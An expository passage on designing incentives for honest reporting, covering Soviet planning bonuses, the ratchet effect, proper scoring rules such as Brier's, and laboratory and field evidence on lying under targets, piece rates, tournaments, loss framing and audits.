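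The planners first propose a target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory may then pick a higher or lower target, and its planned bonus rises or falls by β for each unit of difference. At the end of the year, the planners add α for each unit of output above the chosen target, or subtract γ for each unit below it. The scheme requires γ > β > α > 0.

Suppose γ is 3, β is 1 and α is 0.5. A factory that knows it will produce 100 units does best by choosing a target of 100. If it chose 99, it would give up 1 in planned bonus and get back only 0.5 for the surplus unit. If it chose 101, it would gain 1 in planned bonus but lose 3 for the shortfall.

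When output is uncertain, the factory has to weigh these two mistakes against each other. Let P be the probability that it meets its target. Raising the target by one unit adds β to the planned bonus. If output is high enough, that unit no longer counts as surplus, which costs α. If output is too low, the shortfall grows by one unit, which costs γ. The expected gain from the higher target is therefore

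β − Pα − (1 − P)γ.

The factory raises its target until this gain reaches zero, which happens when

P = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.5, P is 2/2.5, or 0.8, so the factory chooses a target that it expects to meet four times in five.

For instance, suppose the factory thinks any output between 90 and 110 is equally likely, and the planners have proposed a target of 90 with a bonus of 20. If it accepts 90, it can expect a bonus of 25, including payments for surplus output. A target of 94 raises the expected bonus to 26, but a target of 100, its average output, lowers it to 23.75. It does best with 94, which it has an 80 per cent chance of reaching.

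Planners who know the coefficients can tell that a target of 94 from a factory that expects to average 100 is the level the factory will reach with 80 per cent probability, though it may look like the old understatement. They can also ask for a different level by changing a coefficient. Lowering γ to 1.5 makes P equal to 0.5, and the factory then chooses 100. Published Soviet standards required γ to be at least 30 per cent above β and α at least 30 per cent below it. If both differ from β by exactly 30 per cent, P is again 0.5.

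Weitzman recommends setting β in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected one and γ to the cost of an unexpected shortage. For raw materials, γ should probably be high because a shortage can disrupt many later stages of production. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the coefficients.

The target can also affect how hard the factory works. Suppose extra effort can make up any shortfall at a cost equivalent to 2 per unit. This is less than the penalty of 3, so the factory always makes up the shortfall. It then chooses its target using 2 in place of γ, which gives a P of two thirds and a target of about 96.7. The factory has a two-thirds chance of reaching this higher target without extra effort and uses extra effort otherwise, so planners can rely on the target completely.

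The same approach works for other forecasts of a single number. Tilmann Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that a score elicits a chosen percentile only if it essentially penalizes errors at one rate when the outcome is above the forecast and at another when it is below. A penalty on the squared error elicits the average. If a principal asks for a "best estimate" without saying how they will score it, the forecaster has to guess which of these numbers to give.

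A principal can also ask for a range. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a score that penalises the forecaster for the width of the range and adds a further penalty if the outcome falls outside it. To get a 90 per cent range, the principal sets the penalty at 1 point for each unit of width and 20 points for each unit by which the outcome misses. Raising the top of the range by one unit adds 1 point but removes 20 whenever the outcome lies above it, so the forecaster benefits from raising the top until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 5 per cent. The same holds at the bottom, which leaves a 90 per cent chance that the outcome falls within the range.

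### Cautious managers and rising targets

Weitzman's formula assumes that managers care only about their average bonus. A risk-averse manager sets a lower target, because losing money to a shortfall matters more when the total bonus is small. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the bonus, the factory manager in the example sets a target of about 92.9 instead of 94 and meets it 86 per cent of the time. Planners who don't know how cautious a manager is can therefore conclude only that the chance of meeting the target is at least 80 per cent.

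Caution also makes it harder to predict how firms will respond when the planners change the coefficients. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to risk-averse firms. Ekern (1979), in a comment with the same title, showed that the response depends critically on how a firm's aversion to risk changes with the size of its bonus.

A more serious problem arises when planners use this year's output to set next year's target. Managers who see this coming hold back output to avoid a harder target. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Suppose each extra unit produced this year raises next year's proposed target by 0.6 units, while the proposed bonus stays the same. With the coefficients above, a surplus unit adds 0.5 to this year's bonus but takes 0.6 from next year's, so the factory stops once it has met its target. The planners also get worse information,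 because they never see what the factory could have produced.

Weitzman thought the reform made this problem less acute, because it fixed proposed targets and coefficients for five years at a time. He was not sure planners would leave them alone, and noted that they had adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between factories. He returned to the subject in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980). According to Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), that paper also assumed that planners decide in advance how to revise targets. They argue that planners usually make no such commitment.

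In the model of Freixas and colleagues, a planner deals for two years with a factory that may be productive or unproductive. A productive factory makes more profit if the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, because the planner then offers easier terms, so it has a reason to produce little in the first year. To get it to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to pay more per unit in the first year than would make sense if the relationship lasted only that year.

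Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, found that the ratchet effect leads managers to understate capacity only under certain conditions, and that planners can use rising targets to learn how fast capacity is growing. In an experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, workers held back substantially when firms did not compete for them, but hardly at all when firms or workers faced competition.

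Evidence on senior managers also suggests that the effect is not strong. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to test whether managers who did well found their next targets harder. These managers tended to find them easier, especially when their employers could make credible long-term commitments. This fits the theory's emphasis on commitment, although managers' own ratings of difficulty are only an indirect measure of whether they held back.

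### Scoring rules for probabilities

A principal can ask a forecaster for the probability of an event, instead of a target or an answer, and pay according to the stated probability and whether the event happens. A formula for this payment is a *scoring rule*. It is *proper* if forecasters can never raise their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe, and *strictly proper* if doing so always lowers it. Meteorologists were early users of these rules, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the rules' development in the 1970s through economics, psychology and the theory of subjective probability.

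The best-known example comes from a paper that Glenn Brier published in 1950. In a simple version, a forecaster who reports a probability r of rain pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. For a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7, the expected penalty is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)².

The second term is zero only at r = 0.7, so honesty gives the lowest penalty, 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1 to 0.30.

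A linear score encourages forecasters to exaggerate, although it looks just as reasonable. If a forecaster reports a probability r of rain, the score pays r if it rains and 1 − r if it doesn't. At a belief of 0.7, the expected payment is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest at r = 1, where it is 0.7, compared with 0.58 for the honest report. Any belief above one half leads to a report of 1, so the principal can't distinguish a forecaster who is 51 per cent sure from one who is certain.

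Gneiting and Raftery show that scores of this kind can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit them. They examined about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each made by running a weather model five times from different starting conditions. The five results were too close together, and the typical error was about 1.55 times their typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery stretched or shrank the spread and scored the resulting forecasts. Four proper scores were best when the spread was multiplied by between 1.62 and 2.41. A linear score was best at 0.05, so researchers who used it to choose a forecasting method would have picked one that treated its forecasts as almost certain.

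There are many proper scores besides Brier's. Leonard Savage described a general way to construct them in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. The principal draws a convex curve G, one that bends upwards, over the probabilities from 0 to 1. For a report of r, the principal draws the straight line that touches the curve at r. The forecaster earns the height of this line at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't:

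S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r),

where G′ is the slope of the curve. A forecaster with belief p expects the line's height at p. No line that touches a convex curve ever rises above it, so the most the forecaster can expect is the height of the curve itself at p, and reporting p achieves it. Brier's penalties come from the curve G(p) = −p(1 − p). Every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from technical exceptions.

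### When one kind of error costs more

Principals often care more about one kind of error than the other. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert loses 3 by cancelling on a dry day and 1 by going ahead in the rain. Cancelling is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 0.75, the same threshold as for a test with L = 3. The organiser might try to discourage false alarms by tripling the forecaster's Brier penalty on dry days only. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 then chooses r to minimize

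0.7(1 − r)² + 0.9r²,

and the best report is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44.

An organiser who takes this figure literally counts the cost of a false alarm twice. The forecaster has to be more than 90 per cent sure of rain to report above 0.75, so the concert goes ahead on many days when it should not. Less information is lost than under the linear score, because each belief still produces a different report. An organiser who remembers the factor of 3 can work back from a report of 0.44 to a belief of 0.7, but the forecast will mislead anyone who doesn't know about the factor.

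A better approach is to keep the score proper and change which mistakes it penalizes most. The organiser could deduct 3 points from the forecaster when a report above 0.75 leads to a needless cancellation, and 1 point when a lower report leads to a wet concert. The forecaster then shares the organiser's interests and can do no better than report honestly. But this score depends only on which side of 0.75 the report falls, so it is proper but not strictly proper. It is also equivalent to the test that deducts 3 points for an error.

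Other people who use the forecast have different thresholds. A farmer might cover a crop at a 20 per cent chance of rain, and a builder might postpone a job at 50 per cent. Adding up the charges for many such decisions gives another proper score. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that every proper scoring rule can be built this way. The principal decides how much weight to give each threshold, and the score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds gets some weight. Weighting all thresholds equally gives Brier's score.

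An organiser who cares most about decisions with high thresholds could give triple weight to each threshold above one half. The table compares the resulting score with the others for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7. The last row shows the penalties for reports above one half. For lower reports, the penalty is (1 − r)² + 0.5 if it rains and r² if it doesn't.

| Score | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Best report |
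|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − r | r | 1 |
| Brier | (1 − r)² | r² | 0.7 |
| Brier, dry-day penalty tripled | (1 − r)² | 3r² | 0.44 |
| Triple weight above one half | 3(1 − r)² | 3r² − 0.5 | 0.7 |

Under the last score, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 raises the expected penalty by 0.03, while reporting 0.3 instead of 0.2 raises it by 0.01. The forecaster has more reason to be precise where the organiser's decision is sensitive to the forecast, and no reason to report a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

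Robert Winkler proposed asymmetric scores in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) for a different purpose, which was to measure skill. In a town where it rains one day in twenty, a forecaster who says 5 per cent every day has an average Brier penalty of 0.0475. A much more skilful forecaster in a place with changeable weather may have a higher penalty. Under a symmetric score, one half is treated as the hardest probability to forecast everywhere, but an asymmetric score can use the local frequency of rain instead. Winkler applied one of his scores to a large set of American rain forecasts.

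Meteorologists had usually dealt with this problem by dividing a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the improvement that perfect forecasts would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this ratio is generally improper, even if the underlying score is proper. The divisor varies with the weather, so the same error can be penalised more heavily on a dry day than on a wet one, much as it is when the organiser triples the dry-day penalty. For the Brier score, at least, the gain from shading becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

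### Prizes and pay that cannot fall below zero

A proper score keeps forecasters honest only if they want to maximize their score. In a contest, they want to beat other forecasters. Lazear and Rosen (1981), who studied contests between workers, point out that pay depends on the contestants' rank and not on how far apart they are. A forecaster can therefore win the whole prize with a slightly better score, and one with a terrible score is no worse off than one with a mediocre score.

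Suppose ten forecasters all believe that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a 10 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who reports 0.71 instead wins outright if it rains, which raises their chance of winning to 70 per cent. The others have the same incentive, so reports move towards the extremes. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 1 and three report 0. Each then has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and would lower it by switching sides or reporting an honest 0.7.

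The average of these ten reports is 0.7, so the group's forecast is still accurate although every individual report is false. This accuracy depends on the forecasters sharing the same belief and dividing in exactly the right proportions. In a contest with many questions, luck matters less, and accurate forecasters have a better chance of winning without exaggerating. A forecaster who expects to finish in the middle still has a reason to gamble, because finishing last is no worse.

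A floor on pay has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster earns £100 minus £400 times the Brier penalty, and believes the chance of rain is 0.7. An honest report earns £64 if it rains and loses £96 if it doesn't, for an average gain of £16. Reporting that rain is certain earns £100 or loses £300, for an average loss of £20. Now suppose the forecaster can't pay anything back, so every loss becomes zero. Because this removes the penalty for overconfidence but keeps the reward, the honest report now averages about £45 and the claim of certainty averages £70.

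The principal can restore the incentive to be honest by raising the basic payment to £400, so that pay never reaches the floor. The honest forecaster then earns £316 on average, which is a lot to pay for one forecast. Smaller stakes are cheaper. With a basic payment of £100 and a maximum penalty of £100, honesty is again the best policy and the honest forecaster earns £79 on average. But a forecaster who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would earn £75, so there is little reason to put effort into the forecast.

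Some scores require a floor. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Anyone who gave it a probability of zero owes an infinite amount. In a 1971 study, Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, according to a post on the blog Decision Science News. This caps the penalty at about 6.9 with natural logarithms and distorts incentives only for probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

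### Paying someone to find out

Forecasters usually have to do some work to form a belief worth reporting, and the principal can't see how much they did. The ratio of rewards to penalties determines what they report, but the size of the payments determines whether they investigate. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and a forecaster can find out for certain whether it will happen at a cost of 6. The principal can't charge the forecaster anything, and uses a Brier score to set the payment, from nothing for the worst possible report to s for a perfect one. A forecaster who doesn't investigate reports 50 per cent and earns 0.75s, while one who investigates earns s. The extra 0.25s covers the cost only if s is at least 24.

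A prize for naming the right outcome is cheaper for the principal than the Brier score. A reporter who guesses wins half the time, so a prize of 12 is enough to make investigating worthwhile. The prize is cheaper because it pays a reporter who knows nothing half the maximum on average, while the Brier score pays three quarters. However, the principal no longer learns how sure the reporter is, because a reporter who is 70 per cent sure after investigating names the same outcome as one who is certain.

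Wu's *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (2024) studies a reporter who estimates a number, such as the size of a market, and chooses how precise to make the estimate. More precision may cost more. The principal wants the most precise estimate possible but has a fixed budget and can't fine the reporter. The best scheme is a prize that pays the whole budget if the estimate is within a certain distance of the truth and nothing otherwise. Wu proves this for any cost of precision and any attitude to risk, provided that the distribution of errors belongs to a class that includes most standard ones, such as the bell curve.

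The prize gives little reason for extra work if the distance is too large or too small. Suppose a reporter can work harder and cut the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.5. If the estimate must be within 1 of the truth, the extra work raises the chance of winning from 68 to 95 per cent. If it need only be within 3, the reporter wins almost every time without the extra work. If it must be within 0.1, the extra work raises the chance only from 8 to 16 per cent.

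The reporter in Wu's model has an incentive to be honest because their beliefs are symmetrical around the most likely value, and reporting that value gives the best chance of winning. If their beliefs were lopsided, the reporter would choose whichever range contained the most probability, which might not include the average. Wu also assumes that the principal has no other use for the budget. He contrasts this with a 1989 model by Kent Osband, in which the principal wants to save money as well as get an accurate forecast, and the best payment depends on the squared error.

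Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, reach a similar result when the truth is one of several possibilities and an investigation either reveals it or reveals nothing. More effort makes success more likely. If the principal eventually learns the truth, the best contract pays only when the report matches it, so a reporter who has found the truth has no reason to hide it. If the principal sees only a noisy result, such as the value of an investment made on the reporter's advice, Shao and Fang propose a contract that is close to the best of those that keep reports honest.

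In their model, a reporter can't say "I found nothing". If the investigation fails, the reporter must still name one of the possibilities, and the principal can't tell that it is a guess. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities, and an investigation costs 6 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A reporter who doesn't investigate can guess correctly a quarter of the time, so the prize for a correct report has to be at least 10 to make investigating worthwhile. With a prize of 10, the principal pays 8.50 on average, and one report in five is a guess.

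Adding an option to admit failure can solve this at almost no cost. If an admission earns 2.50, a quarter of the prize, a reporter who found nothing does as well by admitting it as by guessing. The average payment is still 8.50, and a slightly larger payment for admissions makes admitting failure strictly better than guessing. The payment works like the reward for a blank answer, with a confidence threshold of one quarter. A much larger payment would be expensive because a reporter who never investigated could also collect it by claiming to have found nothing. If an admission earned 5, the prize would have to rise to 12.50 to keep the reporter investigating, and the average payment would rise to 11.

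## Laboratory experiments with people

A principal can use theory to work out when lying pays, but not how many people will then lie. Experimenters measure how many do by letting people privately observe an outcome and paying them according to what they report. With no audits or sanctions, a person who cared only about money would lie whenever a false report paid more than the truth.

### The private die roll

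The standard task comes from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), in which students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs, worth about 80 US cents each, and a report of 6 earned nothing. Only the first roll counted, but students could roll again to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing could not prove that a report was true or false.

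If everyone were honest, each payoff would appear in about one report in six. The table compares this with what 389 students reported the first time they took part.

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if all are honest (%) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Reported (%) | 6.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 27.2 | 35.0 |

The totals limit how many students can have been honest, although no single report proves a lie. The 6.4 per cent of students who reported a 6 earned nothing, so they were presumably telling the truth. Honest students roll a 6 one time in six, so they made up at most six times that share, or 39 per cent of the group. Another 35 per cent claimed 5 francs, about 18 percentage points more than chance would produce. Full liars, who would have claimed 5 francs whatever they rolled, made up at most 22 per cent of the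 group. This limit is higher than 18 per cent because some full liars really did roll a 5.

The average report was about 3.5 francs. It would have been 2.5 if every student had been honest and 5 if every student had claimed the maximum, so the group took about two fifths of the extra money that lying could have earned.

The large number of 4s is harder to explain. If students only weighed the money against a dislike of lying, those willing to turn a low roll into a 4 would also turn a real 4 into a 5, and 4s would be no more common than expected by chance. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think that some students chose 4 because it looks more honest than a 5. They asked other people to guess what the students had reported. Those new to the task guessed on average that 28 per cent had claimed 5 francs and 17 per cent had claimed 4. They therefore expected about as many claims of 4 as chance would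 produce, although many of the students' claims of 4 were false.

Some participants may have claimed less than the maximum for reasons other than honesty. When the experimenters removed the die roll and let 34 students choose any payment from 0 to 5 francs, five took less than the maximum.

Students also became less honest with practice. Among 111 who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 to 77 per cent. By the same arithmetic, at most 27 per cent were honest the second time and up to 42 per cent were full liars. People at work often file the same kind of report every week or quarter, so experiments that observe only a first report may underestimate how much they lie.

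*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies and found that people lie surprisingly little. On average, participants took only about a quarter of the extra money they could have earned by lying. The review attributes this mainly to people wanting to be honest and wanting to look honest. Hafalir and Menzies include the desire to be honest in their contracts as a lying cost. The desire to look honest would explain the extra 4s.

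### Larger stakes and the risk of exposure

Raising the stakes in the die task makes little difference to how much people lie, even though a larger reward gap should tempt more of them. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payments, about a third of 80 students claimed the maximum, compared with 39 per cent of 79 students at the normal rate. An early version of the review by Abeler and colleagues found almost no increase in the average report when stakes rose 500-fold.

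That finding rests largely on data from *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017), which also describes a task in which stakes do matter. Kajackaite and Gneezy recruited 1,200 people in San Diego. In their die game, participants rolled a die in private and won a prize if they reported a 5. In their "mind game", they thought of a number before rolling and won if they said the roll matched it. A hidden camera could expose a lie in the die game, but nothing could expose one in the mind game. An honest participant had a one in six chance of winning either game.

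Each cell of the table below represents 75 people. The share who would lie after losing is estimated from the number of winning reports, after allowing for those who really won.

| Prize | Die game: claimed to win | Die game: would lie | Mind game: claimed to win | Mind game: would lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 10% | 32% | 18% |
| $5 | 29% | 15% | 47% | 36% |
| $20 | 33% | 20% | 41% | 29% |
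| $50 | 23% | 8% | 49% | 39% |

As the prize grew, lying increased in the mind game, though not at every step, but showed no significant trend in the die game. In a second version of the mind game, where a false claim to have won took the prize away from another participant, the share claiming to have won rose from 28 per cent for a $1 prize to 49 per cent for prizes of $20 and $50.

Kajackaite and Gneezy conclude that a larger prize in the die game makes lying more profitable but also makes people more afraid of exposure, because an experimenter might go to more trouble to catch someone who takes $50 than someone who takes $1. In the honesty condition, the perceived probability of detection therefore rises with the reward gap. The mind game removes the fear of exposure, so a larger prize only makes lying more profitable. Men also lied more than women in the die game but not significantly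 more in the mind game. Greater caution about exposure among women could explain this, but the experimenters thought of that explanation only after seeing the result.

The risk of exposure may also explain why Gneezy, using a different task in 2005, found that people lied more when they had more to gain. In his *deception game*, one player knows what each choice would pay both players and sends a true or false message to the other, who then chooses. The rules allow false messages, so senders have little reason to worry about being found out.

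In a 2013 experiment, Gibson and colleagues asked participants to play a chief executive who could earn 1.50 francs by misreporting the company's earnings, and told them that a false report was legal. As the payment for telling the truth fell from 1.50 francs to 0.30, the share who lied rose from 18 to 79 per cent. Each participant made all these choices and could see that the payment for honesty was changing, which may have strengthened the effect.

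Another result fits the exposure explanation less well. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran a version in which students took their winnings from an envelope of coins and dropped the rest in a box, so that nobody could link a report to a person. These students reported about the same numbers as a group whose envelopes the experimenters could trace. But the amounts were small, so students in both groups may have had little fear of exposure.

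Abeler, Becker and Falk telephoned a representative sample of Germans at home and paid them according to the coin tosses they reported. Nobody else could see the coins, yet the reports closely matched what honest people would have said. Students in a laboratory may lie more than other people, or people may lie less at home or when speaking to someone. Either way, a principal can't use the rate of lying among students to estimate the rate among staff or taxpayers.

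Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that high stakes might even reduce cheating when people worry about being exposed, but the evidence is weak. In the die game, fewer people claimed to have won when the prize was $50 than when it was $20, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. $50 is also a small prize, and nobody has shown that people would be as restrained if a year's bonus depended on the report.

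### Targets, piece rates and tournaments

Bonuses often depend on reaching a target, so a small difference in results can make a large difference in pay. A salesperson who is one sale short gains the whole bonus by inventing one sale. In 2003 the economist Michael Jensen argued that firms should abolish such targets and pay in proportion to results. His critics could reply that proportional pay rewards every invented sale.

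Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, studied misreporting among 158 Canadian business students. In each of seven paid rounds, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of letters. Another student checked the words against a list, but each student decided how many correct words to claim. The students tore the covers off their workbooks and handed in the workbooks separately from their claims, so they had reason to think nobody could compare the two. But a final, unpaid round gave each student a different set of letters, which let the experimenters match workbooks to claims without knowing anyone's name. They could therefore identify individual lies, which is not possible in most die-roll studies.

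| Scheme | Payment per round | Correct words per person | Over-claimed words per person | Students who over-claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | $0.40 per word | 41.6 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Target | $3.60 for nine words or more | 43.8 | 4.3 | 54% |
| Tournament | $3.60 for ranking in roughly the top 15 per cent | 42.4 | 1.6 | 32% |

Students paid for reaching a target over-claimed more than two and a half times as many words as the other students and were no more productive. Some of the over-claims may have been careless mistakes, but the gap remained when the experimenters counted only cases in which a student overruled a checker who had marked the work correctly.

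The payments may explain this. Under the target scheme, a student with eight words could gain $3.60 by inventing one more, while a student with five had to invent four to gain the same amount. Under the piece rate, inventing one word gained only 40 cents. Students were more likely to lie when they were close to the target. Each additional word they were short reduced the odds of a false claim that won the bonus by roughly three quarters. Cadsby and colleagues note that Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma found the same pattern in 2004. That earlier study also showed that people lied more when given a target than when paid a fixed sum and told to do their best.

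Under the piece rate, one student still claimed 38 words too many, almost half of all the words over-claimed under that scheme. The biggest liar under the target scheme accounted for only 13 per cent. A target seems to lead more people to tell small lies, while a piece rate leaves room for a few people to tell very big ones. Which does more harm depends on how the principal uses the figures. For example, many small lies could distort a sales forecast, but one obviously absurd claim would not.

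The tournament paid the same prize as the target but led to far less lying. Cadsby and colleagues had tentatively predicted this, because lying in a tournament takes money from other students rather than from the experimenters. Students in a tournament also couldn't know how many words they needed, so they couldn't tell whether a small lie would win the prize. Cadsby and colleagues had found it hard to predict how this uncertainty would affect cheating, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of reluctance to harm other students.

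The study's results are less certain because each scheme had only one session, so anything unusual about a session could look like an effect of the scheme. Also, about a quarter of the words that students added under the target scheme by overruling a checker made no difference to their pay. Some students may have claimed ten or eleven words because exactly nine would look suspicious, but others may have misunderstood the rules. Excluding these words and the rounds in which students had already reached the target makes the difference between the target and the piece rate only borderline statistically significant.

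Missing a target cost these students $3.60, while a manager could lose a job for missing one or for lying about it. The experiment compares the temptation to misreport under different schemes, but its results don't show how people will weigh those larger risks.

### Describing the same payment as a bonus or a penalty

An employer can offer $10 with a $5 bonus for reaching a target, or $15 with a $5 penalty for missing it. Both contracts pay $15 for success and $10 for failure, so the honesty condition is the same. But people who are averse to losses may try harder to avoid losing $5 than to gain it. If they weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the $5 penalty matters to them as much as a $10 bonus. This strengthens their incentive to lie as well as their incentive to work.

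*The Effects of Contract Framing on Misconduct and Entitlement* (Nichol, 2019) compared these two contracts. Ninety-nine American business students had 15 minutes to answer 30 difficult questions, with a target of 25 right answers. The average score was about 15, and only one student reached the target. A computer showed the others their scores and asked them to report a number. The computer told them that their pay depended only on that number and that they would not be caught if they lied, but would have to live with knowing that they had.

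Among students who missed the target, 9 of 49 (18 per cent) exaggerated their scores under the bonus contract, compared with 18 of 49 (37 per cent) under the penalty contract. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 36 percentage points. The observed difference was no longer statistically significant without the students who misremembered both their contract and when they had learned that they could lie.

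The penalty did not lead students to give up on the task and lie instead. Half the students learned before they started that they could lie, and they scored about the same as those who learned afterwards. Students under the two contracts also scored about the same. This isn't strong evidence about effort, because the task was so hard that extra effort may have made little difference to their scores.

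Nichol argues that students with the penalty contract felt that the full $15 already belonged to them. On average, they agreed more strongly that they deserved and were entitled to the money, and students who felt this way were more likely to have lied. But the students answered these questions after reporting their scores, so some may have lied first and then decided that they deserved the money.

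Other experiments have mostly found similar results. In *Cheating and Loss Aversion* (Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan, 2016), participants solved number puzzles and exaggerated their results far more to avoid losing money than to gain it. *The Frame of the Game* (Schindler and Pfattheicher, 2017) found more dishonesty in both a die task and a coin-toss task when payoffs were framed as losses.

However, Charness, Blanco-Jimenez and colleagues (2019), in *Cheating, Incentives, and Money Manipulation*, found no sign of loss aversion in a die-roll task when participants received their earnings in a sealed envelope at the end. When participants handled the money themselves, they cheated less, particularly when they stood to lose it. Being handed the cash may make people feel trusted as well as feel that it is theirs. Overall, the evidence gives some reason to expect more lying under penalties, but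 the size of the effect is uncertain and may depend on how the money changes hands.

Loss aversion also affects the comparison between the +1/−10 and +10/−1 schemes, which have the same gap of 11. Suppose a reporter measures every payoff from zero and counts losses double. The gain from reporting success instead of failure is then 1 + 20 = 21 under +1/−10, but only 10 + 2 = 12 under +10/−1. With an extra sanction of 9 points, counted as 18, the detection probability needed for honesty is 21/39, or 0.54, under the first scheme and 12/30, or 0.40, under the second. For the cautious reporter whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, the first scheme needed the lower probability, 0.24 compared with 0.42. The framing experiments can't show which tendency is stronger, because they change how a payment is described, not its size.

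### Penalties for wrong answers

Test-takers who are unsure of an answer can't lie about what they know, but they can decide whether to guess, and people with the same knowledge may decide differently. On a question with five options, if a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, a blind guess neither gains nor loses on average. A test-taker who can rule out one option gains an average of a sixteenth of a point by guessing.

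A candidate who counts losses double will often skip such a question. The penalty then feels like half a point, and the confidence needed to answer rises from 20 per cent to 33 per cent, so the candidate has to rule out two options to break even. Blank answers may therefore reflect how someone feels about losing marks as well as how much they know.

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga gave participants practice questions from American college admission tests. When wrong answers carried no penalty, everyone answered every question. With a small penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men. The women knew as much as the men and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half the gap. Participants who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

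*The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory, when Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. The gap between men and women in the number of questions skipped fell by 70 per cent. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates.

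An examiner who uses an error penalty to discourage guessing may not get the threshold the formula gives. Removing the penalty makes scores depend less on people's attitudes to risk, but brings back the guessing. Rewarding blanks instead might reduce the effect of loss aversion, although people may still see the reward for a blank as a safe gain that they could lose by answering.

### Which audits reduce lying

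When a principal can carry out only a few audits, who gets audited may matter as much as how many audits there are. In *Three Essays on Strategic Misreporting*, Song compared random audits with "tournament" audits, in which each person's chance of being audited depends on how their report compares with everyone else's.

Comparing firms when choosing which to audit might reduce misreporting. Suppose each unit of pollution that a firm hides saves it 10 if nobody checks and costs it 30 if an auditor finds it. If one firm in five is audited at random, each hidden unit gains the firm 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so the firm hides as much as it can. Now suppose the auditor can roughly estimate each firm's emissions and inspects the firms whose reports fall furthest below the estimates. If every firm hides four units, each still faces a 20 per cent chance of inspection and gains 8 on average.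 But if hiding a fifth unit raises a firm's chance of inspection to 25 per cent, its expected gain falls to zero. Each firm therefore has a reason to hide less than its competitors, even though the number of audits stays the same.

In Song's laboratory experiments, tournament audits reduced misreporting compared with random audits, by about the same amount whether or not honest reporting was equally costly for all participants. The reduction was smaller than the theory predicted because participants lied less than expected under random audits. Song suggests this was because they disliked risk. Her theory also implies that tournament audits have less of an advantage when the principal can afford more audits or when inspections are less reliable.

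The best audit also depends on how the principal pays. Cadsby and colleagues did not test audits, but they expect checks on unusually high claims to work well under a piece rate or in a tournament, where bigger lies can earn more. Such checks would miss most lies under a target scheme, where nobody needs to claim much more than the target. For that scheme, they recommend random checks among everyone who claims to have reached the target. The near misses in their experiment suggest that a principal should look especially closely at claims just above the target, although reporters who learned of this could claim a little more.

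Cadsby and colleagues also raise the possibility that audits replace guilt. Someone who would feel bad about lying to a trusting employer may see being audited as a risk worth taking. If so, an employer who introduces a few weak audits could lose some of the honesty that people show in the die task without deterring enough lying to make up for it.

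## Evidence from schools, firms and governments

Employers and regulators rarely let researchers set the rewards for honesty, and many false reports at work are never discovered. To study such reports, researchers need either a second measurement of the same outcome or a pattern in the reports that honest people would be unlikely to produce.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must send the regulator an audit each year, with readings of the pollutants in their waste water and chimney gases. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which moved to a different auditing system.

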